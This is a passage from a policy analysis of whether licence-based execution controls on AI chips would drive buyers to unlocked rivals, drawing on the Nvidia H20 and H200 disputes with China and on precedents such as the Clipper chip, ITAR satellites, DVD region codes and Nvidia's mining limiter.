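The breadth of the control therefore matters more to buyers than small differences in chip performance. A list of banned models is easy to evade, but an approved list interferes with far more people who have no harmful purpose. Quick, cheap approvals would reduce the number of buyers who leave but would give reviewers less time to find a dangerous model.

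### Fear of being cut off

A buyer whose models all have approval may still want an unlocked chip. An expiring licence lets a regulator, often a foreign one, stop the chip, and the buyer may worry that the regulator would do so in a trade dispute. Attackers might also find a way to trigger the shutdown.

This fear adds an expected loss to the left side of the condition. Suppose the company in the table thinks a shutdown would cost it $5 million. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent a year, the expected loss over four years is about $200,000, which is less than the $360,000 cost of switching, so it stays. At 2 per cent a year the expected loss is about $400,000, and the company would leave even if the control had never blocked anything it wanted to run.

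Such small probabilities are hard to judge, so the regulator's reputation could strongly affect buyers' decisions. A regulator that had once cut off a whole country during a quarrel would struggle to persuade buyers that the chance of a cutoff was only 1 per cent. The design of the control also matters. A chip with a permanent approved list and no expiring licence would leave its owner less exposed to a cutoff, but the regulator could not easily withdraw an approval.

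Unlocked chips can carry similar risks. A European company that buys Ascends relies on Beijing for spare parts and software updates, and it could be subject to the American warning against using the 910C. A buyer that thinks these risks are as large as the risk of having a licence withdrawn has no reason to switch out of distrust.

### The H20 dispute

China's dispute with Nvidia over the weakened H20 shows how a government can react to a suspected control. At first, Chinese companies were eager to buy the chip, spending more than $16 billion on H20s in the first quarter of 2025, according to a report relayed by Shilov (2025) in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent led the buying, probably in part because they expected Washington to cut off the supply.

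Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April. In July, Nvidia said it would resume sales after the American government promised to lift the restriction. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company and demanded that it explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip and provide supporting documents. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

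The statement gave no technical evidence that the H20 itself contained either function. A reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, who was sceptical of the claim for the same reason.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, had published a reply by 6 August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he denied that the company's chips had any of these features and argued that no government should require them. He wrote that a built-in off-switch would be a single point of failure that hostile actors could find and use. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption scheme of the 1990s designed to let the government decrypt communications. He accepted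 software for monitoring or remotely wiping a device if it was optional and the user controlled it.

Reber's security argument also applies to execution controls, at least to designs that accept commands from outside. It is weaker against Petrie's licence, which the chip's owner would know about and which needs no permanent internet connection. An attacker who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences but could not order a running chip to stop.

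Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in its argument. It had just regained permission to sell the H20, and that August its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that the chip could bring in $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter if restrictions eased, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025). The reply had to reassure Beijing and discourage Congress from requiring a control. Reber warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" but gave no sales figures or customer survey to support this.

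Despite the denial, Chinese officials had by December 2025 spent three months discouraging, and in some cases banning, leading technology companies from using the H20, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) reported that Beijing had also barred government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

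According to Just Security, the US government decided in August to allow H20 sales on the condition that Nvidia pay it 15 per cent of the revenue. Observer reports that this arrangement never materialised.

### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Commerce Department published the rules in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

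- Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that Nvidia shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Chinese customers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that entered the United States on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

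None of these conditions restricted what a chip could run after delivery. But the testing requirement sent the chips through an American laboratory, which would be unattractive to a buyer already worried about tampering.

Chinese officials told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported a separate proposal that would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200.

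Chinese customs then stopped the first shipments. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders, and its suppliers suspended production of parts, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer*. In May customs also barred the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card Nvidia had designed for China that AI developers were also buying (Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*). In July an American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

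Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each in the autumn, while about 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, it would be $4,000 a chip, far less than an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as Chinese sales or the sources' count is too high.

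On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason on the earnings call, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In a television interview, she said Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. Nvidia may therefore have ended sales as much because of the chip's age as because of Chinese policy.

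### What Chinese companies wanted to buy

Beijing's orders are poor evidence of what Chinese companies would have chosen. ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about buying the H200 within days of Trump's announcement, four months after the regulator's accusation. Business Day's sources said the companies wanted the H200 because no Chinese chip could match it for training. They considered Chinese chips more suitable for inference, which is where a licensing regime would apply.

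ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also wanted Nvidia chips for inference. By October 2026, they had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, mainly to run trained models. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* attributes the figures to unnamed sources. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million cards, at least twice what Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027.

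The orders probably overstate real demand. One source said Nvidia had warned its partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, which gives every buyer a reason to order more than it needs. Even a tenth of 3 million would be a large order from companies whose government had spent a year telling them to buy Chinese chips.

The same companies had shown little interest in a similar Nvidia card, the RTX 6000D, a year earlier. They thought it cost too much for what it could do, and they hoped the US government would soon allow something better. They came back when that hope faded and computing power remained scarce. Price, performance and availability are enough to explain both decisions without assuming that the companies feared hidden controls.

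The Chinese government's motives are harder to separate. Officials may have believed that Nvidia's chips were unsafe, but they also wanted customers for Huawei and Cambricon and leverage in trade talks. Trump said after his visit to Beijing in May that China had refused the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. In July officials reportedly offered to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. A government worried mainly about remote shutdown would have little reason to allow the chips for training, where an interruption could ruin weeks of work. The offer makes more sense as a way to protect domestic chips in inference, which they already do well.

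The episode is much better evidence about governments than about buyers. Beijing was willing to keep out chips with no proven control, so it would very probably keep out chips with a declared one. Companies in China would then have to use unlocked chips or chips with Chinese controls, even if they preferred locked foreign ones. Such a ban would do far more harm to a country that has no chipmaker like Huawei.

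### What smuggling shows

Some Chinese buyers still go to great trouble to get Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, reported in Business Day, found that leading universities, data-centre companies and organisations linked to the military had tried to get H200s through the grey market while American law banned their sale to China.

American prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia accelerators to China, according to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026). C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs through South-east Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia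 tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted all of its GPUs there. The $4.6 billion covers everything Megaspeed bought, so it does not show how much reached China.

Prices give a better idea of how much buyers prefer Nvidia. In late October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. That is 750,000 yuan for each chip and its share of the server, nearly three times Huawei's list price for a 950DT card. The H200 has 1.2 times the memory bandwidth, so the buyer would pay about 2.5 times as much per unit of bandwidth, probably without a warranty.

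The comparison is rough because the H200 price includes the rest of the server, the 6 million yuan was an offer, not a completed sale, and a buyer may have been unable to get a 950DT at Huawei's list price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a university procurement result from the same month with two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That price is still about 1.5 times the Huawei price per unit of bandwidth.

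The premium these buyers paid for smuggled Nvidia chips suggests that they see Huawei's weaker performance and less familiar software as serious drawbacks, which makes switching less likely for anyone who can still buy from Nvidia. But the Nvidia and Huawei chips were both unlocked, so the premium doesn't measure how much buyers would pay to avoid a lock.

The military-linked buyers have more reason than anyone in China to fear an American off-switch, yet they still sought H200s. They may not have believed the stories about hidden controls, or they may have planned to run the chips in a data centre with no outside connection, where a remote command could not reach them. An expiring licence would defeat that precaution, because a chip that never received a new licence would stop working. If Nvidia's chips had such licences, smuggled chips would be worth much less, and many of these buyers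 would probably turn to Huawei.

### Would European and Israeli makers gain?

CSIS argues that built-in controls could drive away customers far beyond China. It is concerned about the Chip Security Act's location checks, which would not limit how an honest buyer uses the chips. It expects some governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for suppliers they see as more neutral. Companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could then win business even without better chips.

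Its main parallel is the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases, and CSIS gives three reasons: American control through the aircraft's software, rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. It is therefore hard to tell how much the software mattered. An air force also depends on the maker for decades of parts and updates, while many buyers replace their AI chips after four or five years.

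CSIS's forecast includes no figures for lost sales. Since the dispute over the H20, customers outside China have bought far more from Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110 per cent from a year earlier, according to Financial Express. Only $2.4 billion of that came from licensed sales to China. European and Israeli accelerator makers remain far smaller and would struggle to grow quickly because they rely on the same few foundries and memory suppliers as everyone else.

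Nvidia's growth makes it unlikely that talk of tracking and kill switches has caused a large exodus of customers so far, but it does not refute CSIS. Nvidia's chips still have no lock, so customers were reacting at most to the possibility of one. The shortage of accelerators also left them few alternatives. And a small loss would not be visible in such large totals, since another $2 billion in lost sales would have cut the growth rate only from 110 to about 106 per cent.

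Malaysia's possible purchase of Huawei's 910C is the best sign of a government considering other suppliers, though Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* adds that Huawei's large systems use so much power that they would struggle to compete wherever buyers can get AMD or Nvidia hardware.

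Foreign customers can now rent Huawei's chips rather than import them. Huawei Cloud made its Ascend 950 computing service commercially available overseas on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting also avoids much of the installation work, which makes switching considerably easier. No figures for overseas use have appeared yet.

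### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia has begun to require some customers to accept a mild form of control. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking software was optional and open source when it was introduced in December 2025, and that it could not disable a chip. At that point it was software that the user controls, which Reber distinguishes from a hardware off-switch.

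Customers now have less choice. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-east Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. At the end of the month, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia has not said what happens to a company that refuses.

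Nvidia's incentives had changed since August 2025. It no longer expected any revenue from licensed data-centre chips in China, Congress was preparing tougher restrictions, and senators were questioning Huang about smuggling. Eastland notes that Nvidia was now promoting its own tracking software, although its industry group had earlier called such tracking untested.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia announced the wider rule. That is equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the chips the company makes in a year, so most customers had apparently not adopted it while it was optional. They may have disliked the tracking or had no use for another monitoring program.

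If many neoclouds moved to AMD or Huawei over the next year, that would support the argument from distrust. The early signs will be hard to interpret because Nvidia announced the rule only in the past few days, and many neoclouds have already ordered chips for months ahead. A neocloud also gives up much less by reporting a chip's location than it would by accepting a chip that would not run some of its customers' models.

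A survey asking buyers what discount they would want on a locked chip would be more direct evidence, as would a tender in which a buyer rejected a chip and gave its built-in control as the reason. CSIS cites neither, and none of the news reports on the H20, the H200 or Fleet Intelligence mentions such a survey or tender from outside China.

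## What happened when earlier controls bound only some makers?

When earlier controls covered only some makers, buyers' responses ranged from ordering satellites without American parts to not noticing the control. Buyers could get an unrestricted product in every case, and how many did depended mostly on how many wanted the blocked use. A control failed worst when the people who wanted that use were the ones it was supposed to stop. None of these controls governed AI models, and other things usually changed at the same time, so the comparisons are rough.

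### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s AT&T was preparing to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. The National Security Agency hurriedly designed a different encryption chip for the device, called the Clipper chip, which let the government decrypt calls with a key it kept in reserve, an arrangement known as key escrow. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and in return the government promised to buy many of the devices, according to cryptographer Matt Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

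Officials planned to buy 9,000 of the devices at about $1,000 each, half what the FBI was paying for its existing secure phones, according to a government memo published by the privacy group EPIC (1993). Blaze writes that the government was the only major customer. Most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

He blames the high price as well as the key escrow. The memo gives the same price for a version with ordinary encryption, so that version might have sold badly too. Nvidia later cited Clipper as a warning that backdoors undermine trust, but we can't tell from these sales how many buyers the backdoor put off and how many didn't want a $1,000 encrypted phone.

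### Limits on exporting encryption

The US government also restricted the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of its key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the 1990s to try them all, and each extra bit doubles that number. Foreign customers could often get only 40-bit versions of American web browsers.

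The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says these limits were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government some influence over what companies developed.

At the end of 1996 the government used that influence to offer exporters a bargain. A company could export encryption of any strength after a single review if the product allowed recovery of the key. Products without key recovery were limited to 56-bit keys, and even that was a temporary concession. A licensing regime for AI chips would similarly offer foreign buyers a powerful product with a built-in control.

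Foreign companies did not have to accept the American terms, although every major producing country had some export limits. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard. A company whose staff worked on the study had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average.

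Some foreign products made up for the weak encryption in American ones. London-based Baltimore Technologies sold WebSecure, a program that routed a browser's traffic through its own software and encrypted it with a 128-bit key. Users could get stronger encryption while keeping their American browser.

The German company Brokat entered Internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. A US presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for Internet banking. Encryption brought in no more than 10 per cent of Brokat's revenue, so American companies may have lost sales of entire banking systems because their encryption was weaker.

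The survey by Hoffman and colleagues counted products but not how many people used them. It found 149 more foreign products than an earlier survey had in December 1997, partly because the researchers searched better. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because they discovered a single company with five products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the export limits, paid for part of the work.

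Hoffman and colleagues also summarize a 1996 government study that found American software still dominated world markets. The study noted that customers had no good way to check how strong encryption was, so some bought foreign products with impressive labels, even when those products were less secure than advertised.

The government loosened the limits in January 2000, but it still reviewed products before sale, required reports afterwards, and could examine sales to foreign governments and military organisations, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). James Lewis, a technology policy analyst, argues in CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* that foreign companies had been displacing American software makers until then, and that the Americans quickly won the market back. He gives no sales figures. If he is right, companies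 can lose a good deal of business because of their country's controls and later recover it.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count while American and British politicians were discussing mandatory backdoors. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44 per cent of the foreign products were free. After the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, people in France, Germany and Tanzania each continued a version of it.

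Schneier and colleagues conclude that criminals could easily switch to foreign products, so a backdoor would mostly expose people who had nothing to hide from the government. Their evidence shows that alternatives existed, but it is weaker on quality, which they judged from marketing material. They also acknowledge that American products were the most widely used.

The export limits probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users, who used whatever came with their browser. Anyone with a serious reason to hide could download something stronger. According to the National Research Council, even intelligence officials expected to lose ground to encryption eventually.

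### Satellites without American parts

A communications satellite is much harder to supply than a computer program. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, published in The Space Review in 2006, puts the cost of an average large satellite at $200 million to $500 million. Five companies dominated the business, three American and two European.

The US State Department controlled commercial satellite exports for most of the period from 1976 to 1996 under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which treat satellites as weapons. The more lenient Commerce Department took over in 1996. Two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, were then accused of helping China work out why its rockets had failed, and Congress moved satellites back under ITAR from 1999. Hoffner (2020) gives this history in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*.

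ITAR also applied to American parts inside foreign satellites, and American rules prohibited launching anything with such parts on cheap Chinese rockets. In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. Indonesia's Indosat ordered one, Palapa-D, for a Chinese launch in 2009, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

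By 2006 Chinese operators had ordered at least six satellites from European and Israeli makers since the rules changed and none that fell under the American rules. The Space Review also names three customers outside China that went to the European maker Astrium:

- Arabsat chose it over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, for two satellites in 2003.
- Telesat Canada chose it because of the paperwork that ITAR required.
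- Intelsat chose it in 2000 but bought from an American maker again in 2004, as part of a larger deal.

Other foreign companies kept buying American satellites but avoided American components in the satellites they built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) surveyed 3,780 organisations for the Commerce Department. Of these, 257 said that export controls had led foreign buyers to avoid American parts or design them out, and 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. Some respondents reported that some customers would pay more to avoid an American supplier, and that others were surprised that a licence could add six months to a contract.

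### How much of the satellite market did the rules cost?

The American share of the satellite market fell after 1999, but estimates of the fall vary widely, partly because some are based on orders and others on revenue or on communications satellites alone. TerraDaily reported on new orders in 2000, and Issue Number One, a student news site, relayed figures from the Aerospace Industries Association.

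| Source | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|
| TerraDaily | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by the 2006 essay) |
| Issue Number One | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 69% (2013) |

Percentages can swing a lot in such a small market. According to TerraDaily's report, California's makers of commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator, received 13 new orders in 2000, and their European competitors received 16. The Californian companies had 45 per cent of those 29 orders. If three of the European orders had gone to them, they would have had 55 per cent.

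Estimates of lost sales vary even more. The Aerospace Industries Association said American manufacturers lost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. Issue Number One reported nearly the same amount, $20.8 billion, as the loss each year. The annual figure can't be right, because satellite makers worldwide earned less than $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite (2000).

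The Space Review estimates lost sales of $2.5 billion to $6 billion from 1999 to about 2006, roughly half of them in China. The Commerce Department's surveys found losses of $588 million a year in 2003–06 and $988 million to $2 billion in total for 2009–12. The later total is about $250 million to $500 million a year, or roughly the price of one large satellite. The companies that supplied these figures wanted looser rules and were estimating sales they might have won.

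Hoffner doubts that the rules caused most of the fall in the American share. That share was already recovering by 2009, and it reached 69 per cent in 2013 while satellites were still under ITAR. William Reinsch, a trade lobbyist, had described the lost share as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

Hoffner also points out that the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Many of the satellites in the 1996–98 baseline therefore date from orders in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied, so the baseline doesn't show how American makers did under looser rules.

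The collapse of the dot-com boom is another explanation. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large planned network. These were American operators, so their failure probably hurt American manufacturers most. European governments were also building up their own satellite industries, as CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2008) describes.

The delay between order and launch also partly weakens Hoffner's argument. Satellites launched in 2002–05 were mostly ordered after the 1999 change, so the timing of the fall fits the rules as well as the recession. The American share in TerraDaily's report had already dropped in 2000, before the recession of 2001. American makers probably lost some customers because of the rules, especially in China, but the recovery under the same rules makes it hard to blame the rules for a permanent decline.

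### What became of the ITAR-free satellites

The market for ITAR-free satellites was small. In Via Satellite's *Thales CEO Seznec ITAR Reform Would Make Life Easier for Satellite Industry* (2011), Reynald Seznec, the head of Thales Alenia Space, put it at an average of one satellite and one payload a year.

The company, the most successful maker outside the controls, had given up the product line by 2013. According to SpaceNews, it blamed the State Department's attempts to bring every satellite part, however small, under ITAR. Hoffner says investigators also found that the company's best-selling ITAR-free model had contained American parts all along. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex in New York, had shipped them without the necessary licences.

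Other companies later took up the idea. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* reports that foreign space companies are still trying to win business with products they call ITAR-free.

China later developed its own satellites, and by 2006 it had sold its DFH-4 design to Nigeria and Venezuela. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that American controls on satellite technology delayed rivals without stopping them. The paper also finds that controls worked better while the supply chain was concentrated in a few places, and lost most of their effect once the technology became common.

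The Cold War controls that Western countries coordinated against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom had a similar weakness. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the growing list of controlled goods weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still got key technologies. It predicts that the American controls on China will run into the same problems.

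### DVD region codes

Film studios wanted to release DVDs at different times and prices in different countries, so in the late 1990s they divided the world into six main regions. Each disc carries a code for the regions where it may play, and a compliant player won't play discs coded only for other regions. Manufacturers of players had to agree to enforce the codes to get a licence for the discs' encryption system.

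Many makers of cheap players included the check but left an easy way to turn it off, often a sequence of buttons on the remote control. In 2000, American shops were selling the Apex AD-600A, a cheap Chinese-made player with a hidden menu that let users disable the check. Shops in Britain and Australia openly advertised multi-region players, which usually played films as well as other players and often cost no more.

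Buyers' interest depended on where they lived. Many films came out first in the United States, where discs were often cheaper and the selection was larger, so British and Australian viewers had good reason to import discs. Many European televisions could also display the American video format. Few Americans wanted foreign discs, and most of their televisions couldn't display the European format. Americans who bought ordinary players may never have noticed the restriction, so their purchases don't show that they accepted it.

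The studios responded with discs that checked whether a player accepted every region and would not play if it did. Owners of many players could get around this by manually selecting a single region. Australia and New Zealand later added exceptions to their copyright laws that let people bypass region codes.

Reliable figures for how many viewers used region-free players are hard to find. Studios kept putting region codes on DVDs for many years, which suggests that the codes still served some purpose among people who bought their discs locally. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs have no region codes, but by the time they arrived, many films were opening around the world within days and streaming had replaced much of the disc market. The studios' decision to drop the codes is therefore weak evidence that region-free players had made them ineffective.

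### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for an execution control because it slowed consumer GPUs during one kind of computation. In 2021, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running huge numbers of calculations on GPUs, a process called mining. Miners bought so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 25% of the GPUs sold in the first quarter of that year.

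In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with software that looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, without slowing games. From May it put the limiter in new versions of several faster cards. Nvidia also began selling miners a separate line of processors that couldn't be connected to a screen.

AMD decided not to follow, and one of its product managers told the magazine *PC Gamer* in March 2021 that the company would not block mining or any other workload. Miners could also buy older Nvidia cards without a limiter, including second-hand ones.

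Suppose a miner buys an $800 card that earns $4 a day and uses 40 cents' worth of electricity. The card pays for itself in 222 days. If the limiter halves the earnings but electricity use stays the same, the miner makes $1.60 a day after electricity and needs 500 days. Gamers lose nothing, and they benefit if miners leave more cards in the shops.

Prices fell soon after the limiter spread. The German website 3DCenter, which tracked shops in Germany and Austria, found Nvidia's newest cards selling for about three times their list price in mid-May 2021 and AMD's for a little over twice. By July, both were selling for roughly one and a half times list price.

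Most of that fall probably happened because Ethereum lost more than half its value between mid-May and late June and China was shutting down cryptocurrency mining. AMD's cards, which had no limiter, also became much cheaper. Ethereum then rose to a record in November, and by the end of the year both companies' cards were again selling for nearly twice their list price. By then, most of the current-generation cards Nvidia was making had the limiter. If the limiter had deterred miners, Nvidia's prices should have risen much less than AMD's.

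The limiter didn't lead many buyers to switch to AMD either. Nvidia kept about four-fifths of desktop graphics card shipments through 2021. AMD's cards at the time read memory more slowly than Nvidia's comparable ones, which made them worse at Ethereum mining. An RX 6800 XT mined at about two-thirds the speed of an unrestricted RTX 3080, though it was faster than one with the full limit. AMD was also short of factory capacity and couldn't have supplied many more cards.

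Demand for Nvidia's separate mining processors was brief. They earned the company $550 million in its 2022 financial year, but only $24 million in the final quarter, which ended in January 2022. Miners eventually defeated the limiter, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

The case is still useful for AI chips because it shows that most buyers will accept a locked GPU if the lock blocks something they don't do. It is much weaker evidence of whether buyers who want the blocked use will switch to another maker, because the shortage kept many of them from buying the GPUs they preferred.

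### Copiers and software that recognise banknotes

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. Some detect a pattern of small rings that appears on many currencies. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed the pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a copier that rejected banknotes. Some image programs use a different detector. Adobe added one to Photoshop in 2003, using software from a group of central banks, and the program will not open scans of many banknotes.

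Adobe joined voluntarily, but some other software makers did not. A counterfeiter could keep an older version of Photoshop or download GIMP, a free image editor without the detector, and either was good enough for the job.

Some Photoshop users complained when they discovered its banknote detector, but users did not noticeably move to other programs. Hardly any of Adobe's customers needed to edit banknotes, and designers with a legitimate reason could ask a central bank for suitable images. Copier makers also had little to gain from advertising that their machines could copy banknotes well.

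It is much harder to tell how far the detectors reduced counterfeiting. The European Central Bank reported 554,000 counterfeit euro notes withdrawn in 2024, or about 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. Special paper, holograms and police work also keep that number down. In the United States, digitally printed notes grew from less than 1 per cent of detected counterfeits in 1995 to about 50 per cent ten years later, although much of that rise came before Photoshop had its detector.

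The detectors mainly discourage casual counterfeiters, such as a teenager with a scanner. They can still do this even though free alternatives are easy to get online. Professional gangs can use unrestricted equipment, and the central banks rely on other measures against them.

### How the cases compare

The table lists the Clipper chip separately from the export limits because their customers and outcomes differed. Its judgements are approximate, especially in the last column.

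| Control | How many buyers wanted the blocked use? | How good was the outside product? | How easily could makers supply it? | Did the control's purpose survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | few wanted an encrypted phone at all | at least as good | fairly easily | no, hardly anyone but the government bought it |
| Encryption export limits | banks and many businesses | about as good on average | very easily, by copying software | for a few years, mainly among ordinary users |
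| Satellite controls | Chinese operators and some others | good enough to win large orders | slowly, from a few companies | partly, by delaying China |
| DVD region codes | many people in some countries, few in the United States | just as good | easily, often with a menu setting | partly, mostly where people bought local discs |
| Mining limiter | miners, perhaps a quarter of buyers in early 2021 | slower than unrestricted Nvidia cards | with difficulty during a shortage | unclear |
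| Banknote detection | very few | good enough | very easily | largely, against casual counterfeiters |

Encryption software and image editors were equally easy to get from outside makers, but the limits on encryption and the banknote detection in image editors had very different results. Businesses wanted strong encryption for ordinary reasons, such as protecting payments, so foreign companies could build a business on selling it. There was little legitimate business in software for copying banknotes. In this respect, a narrow control on AI models would be more like banknote detection, and a broad one would be more like the encryption limits.

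A control's usefulness also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Banknote detection can let professional counterfeiters through and still be useful. An encryption backdoor is meant to catch terrorists and organised criminals, who have the strongest reasons to find an alternative. Execution controls would probably resemble the backdoor, because someone who wants a model for an attack would go to more trouble to avoid them than a hobbyist would. The controls could therefore cover nearly all users and still miss the people they were designed to stop.

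The satellite and mining cases suggest that buyers switch makers more slowly when supply is scarce. In both cases, switching was hard to measure because a recession or a crash in cryptocurrency prices was moving the market at the same time.

### Where AI chips differ

AI chips are far harder to make than most of these products. A programmer can copy encryption software at no cost, and dozens of factories could make DVD players. Satellite makers needed test facilities that cost tens of millions of dollars, according to The Space Review, while an advanced chip factory costs billions. An outside chipmaker also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies can't yet make in volume.

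Alcatel raised its share of the satellite market from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. In a year with about 30 orders, a gain of ten percentage points takes only three more satellites, and Alcatel already had the engineers and facilities to build them. Huawei would have to make millions more chips to gain ten percentage points of the world's AI computing power. Outside makers are therefore likely to take customers from makers of locked chips much more slowly than foreign companies took customers in the earlier cases, even if many buyers want to switch.

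Small buyers are harder to control because they need only a few chips and can combine weaker ones. CEPA's article describes how American limits on exporting powerful computers ran into this problem in the 1990s, since buyers could link several permitted chips to get the performance of a forbidden one. A trained model will often run on several slower chips too.

Most of the earlier cases had no close equivalent to renting out chips. A DVD player serves one household, but a few thousand unlocked chips rented out from one data centre could serve far more people than the same number of cards sold in shops.

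The American government also had leverage over the European satellite makers that it may not keep over Chinese chipmakers. Thales Alenia Space depended on American parts even when trying to avoid them. Chinese chip designers are moving production to domestic factories, although those factories still use foreign equipment.

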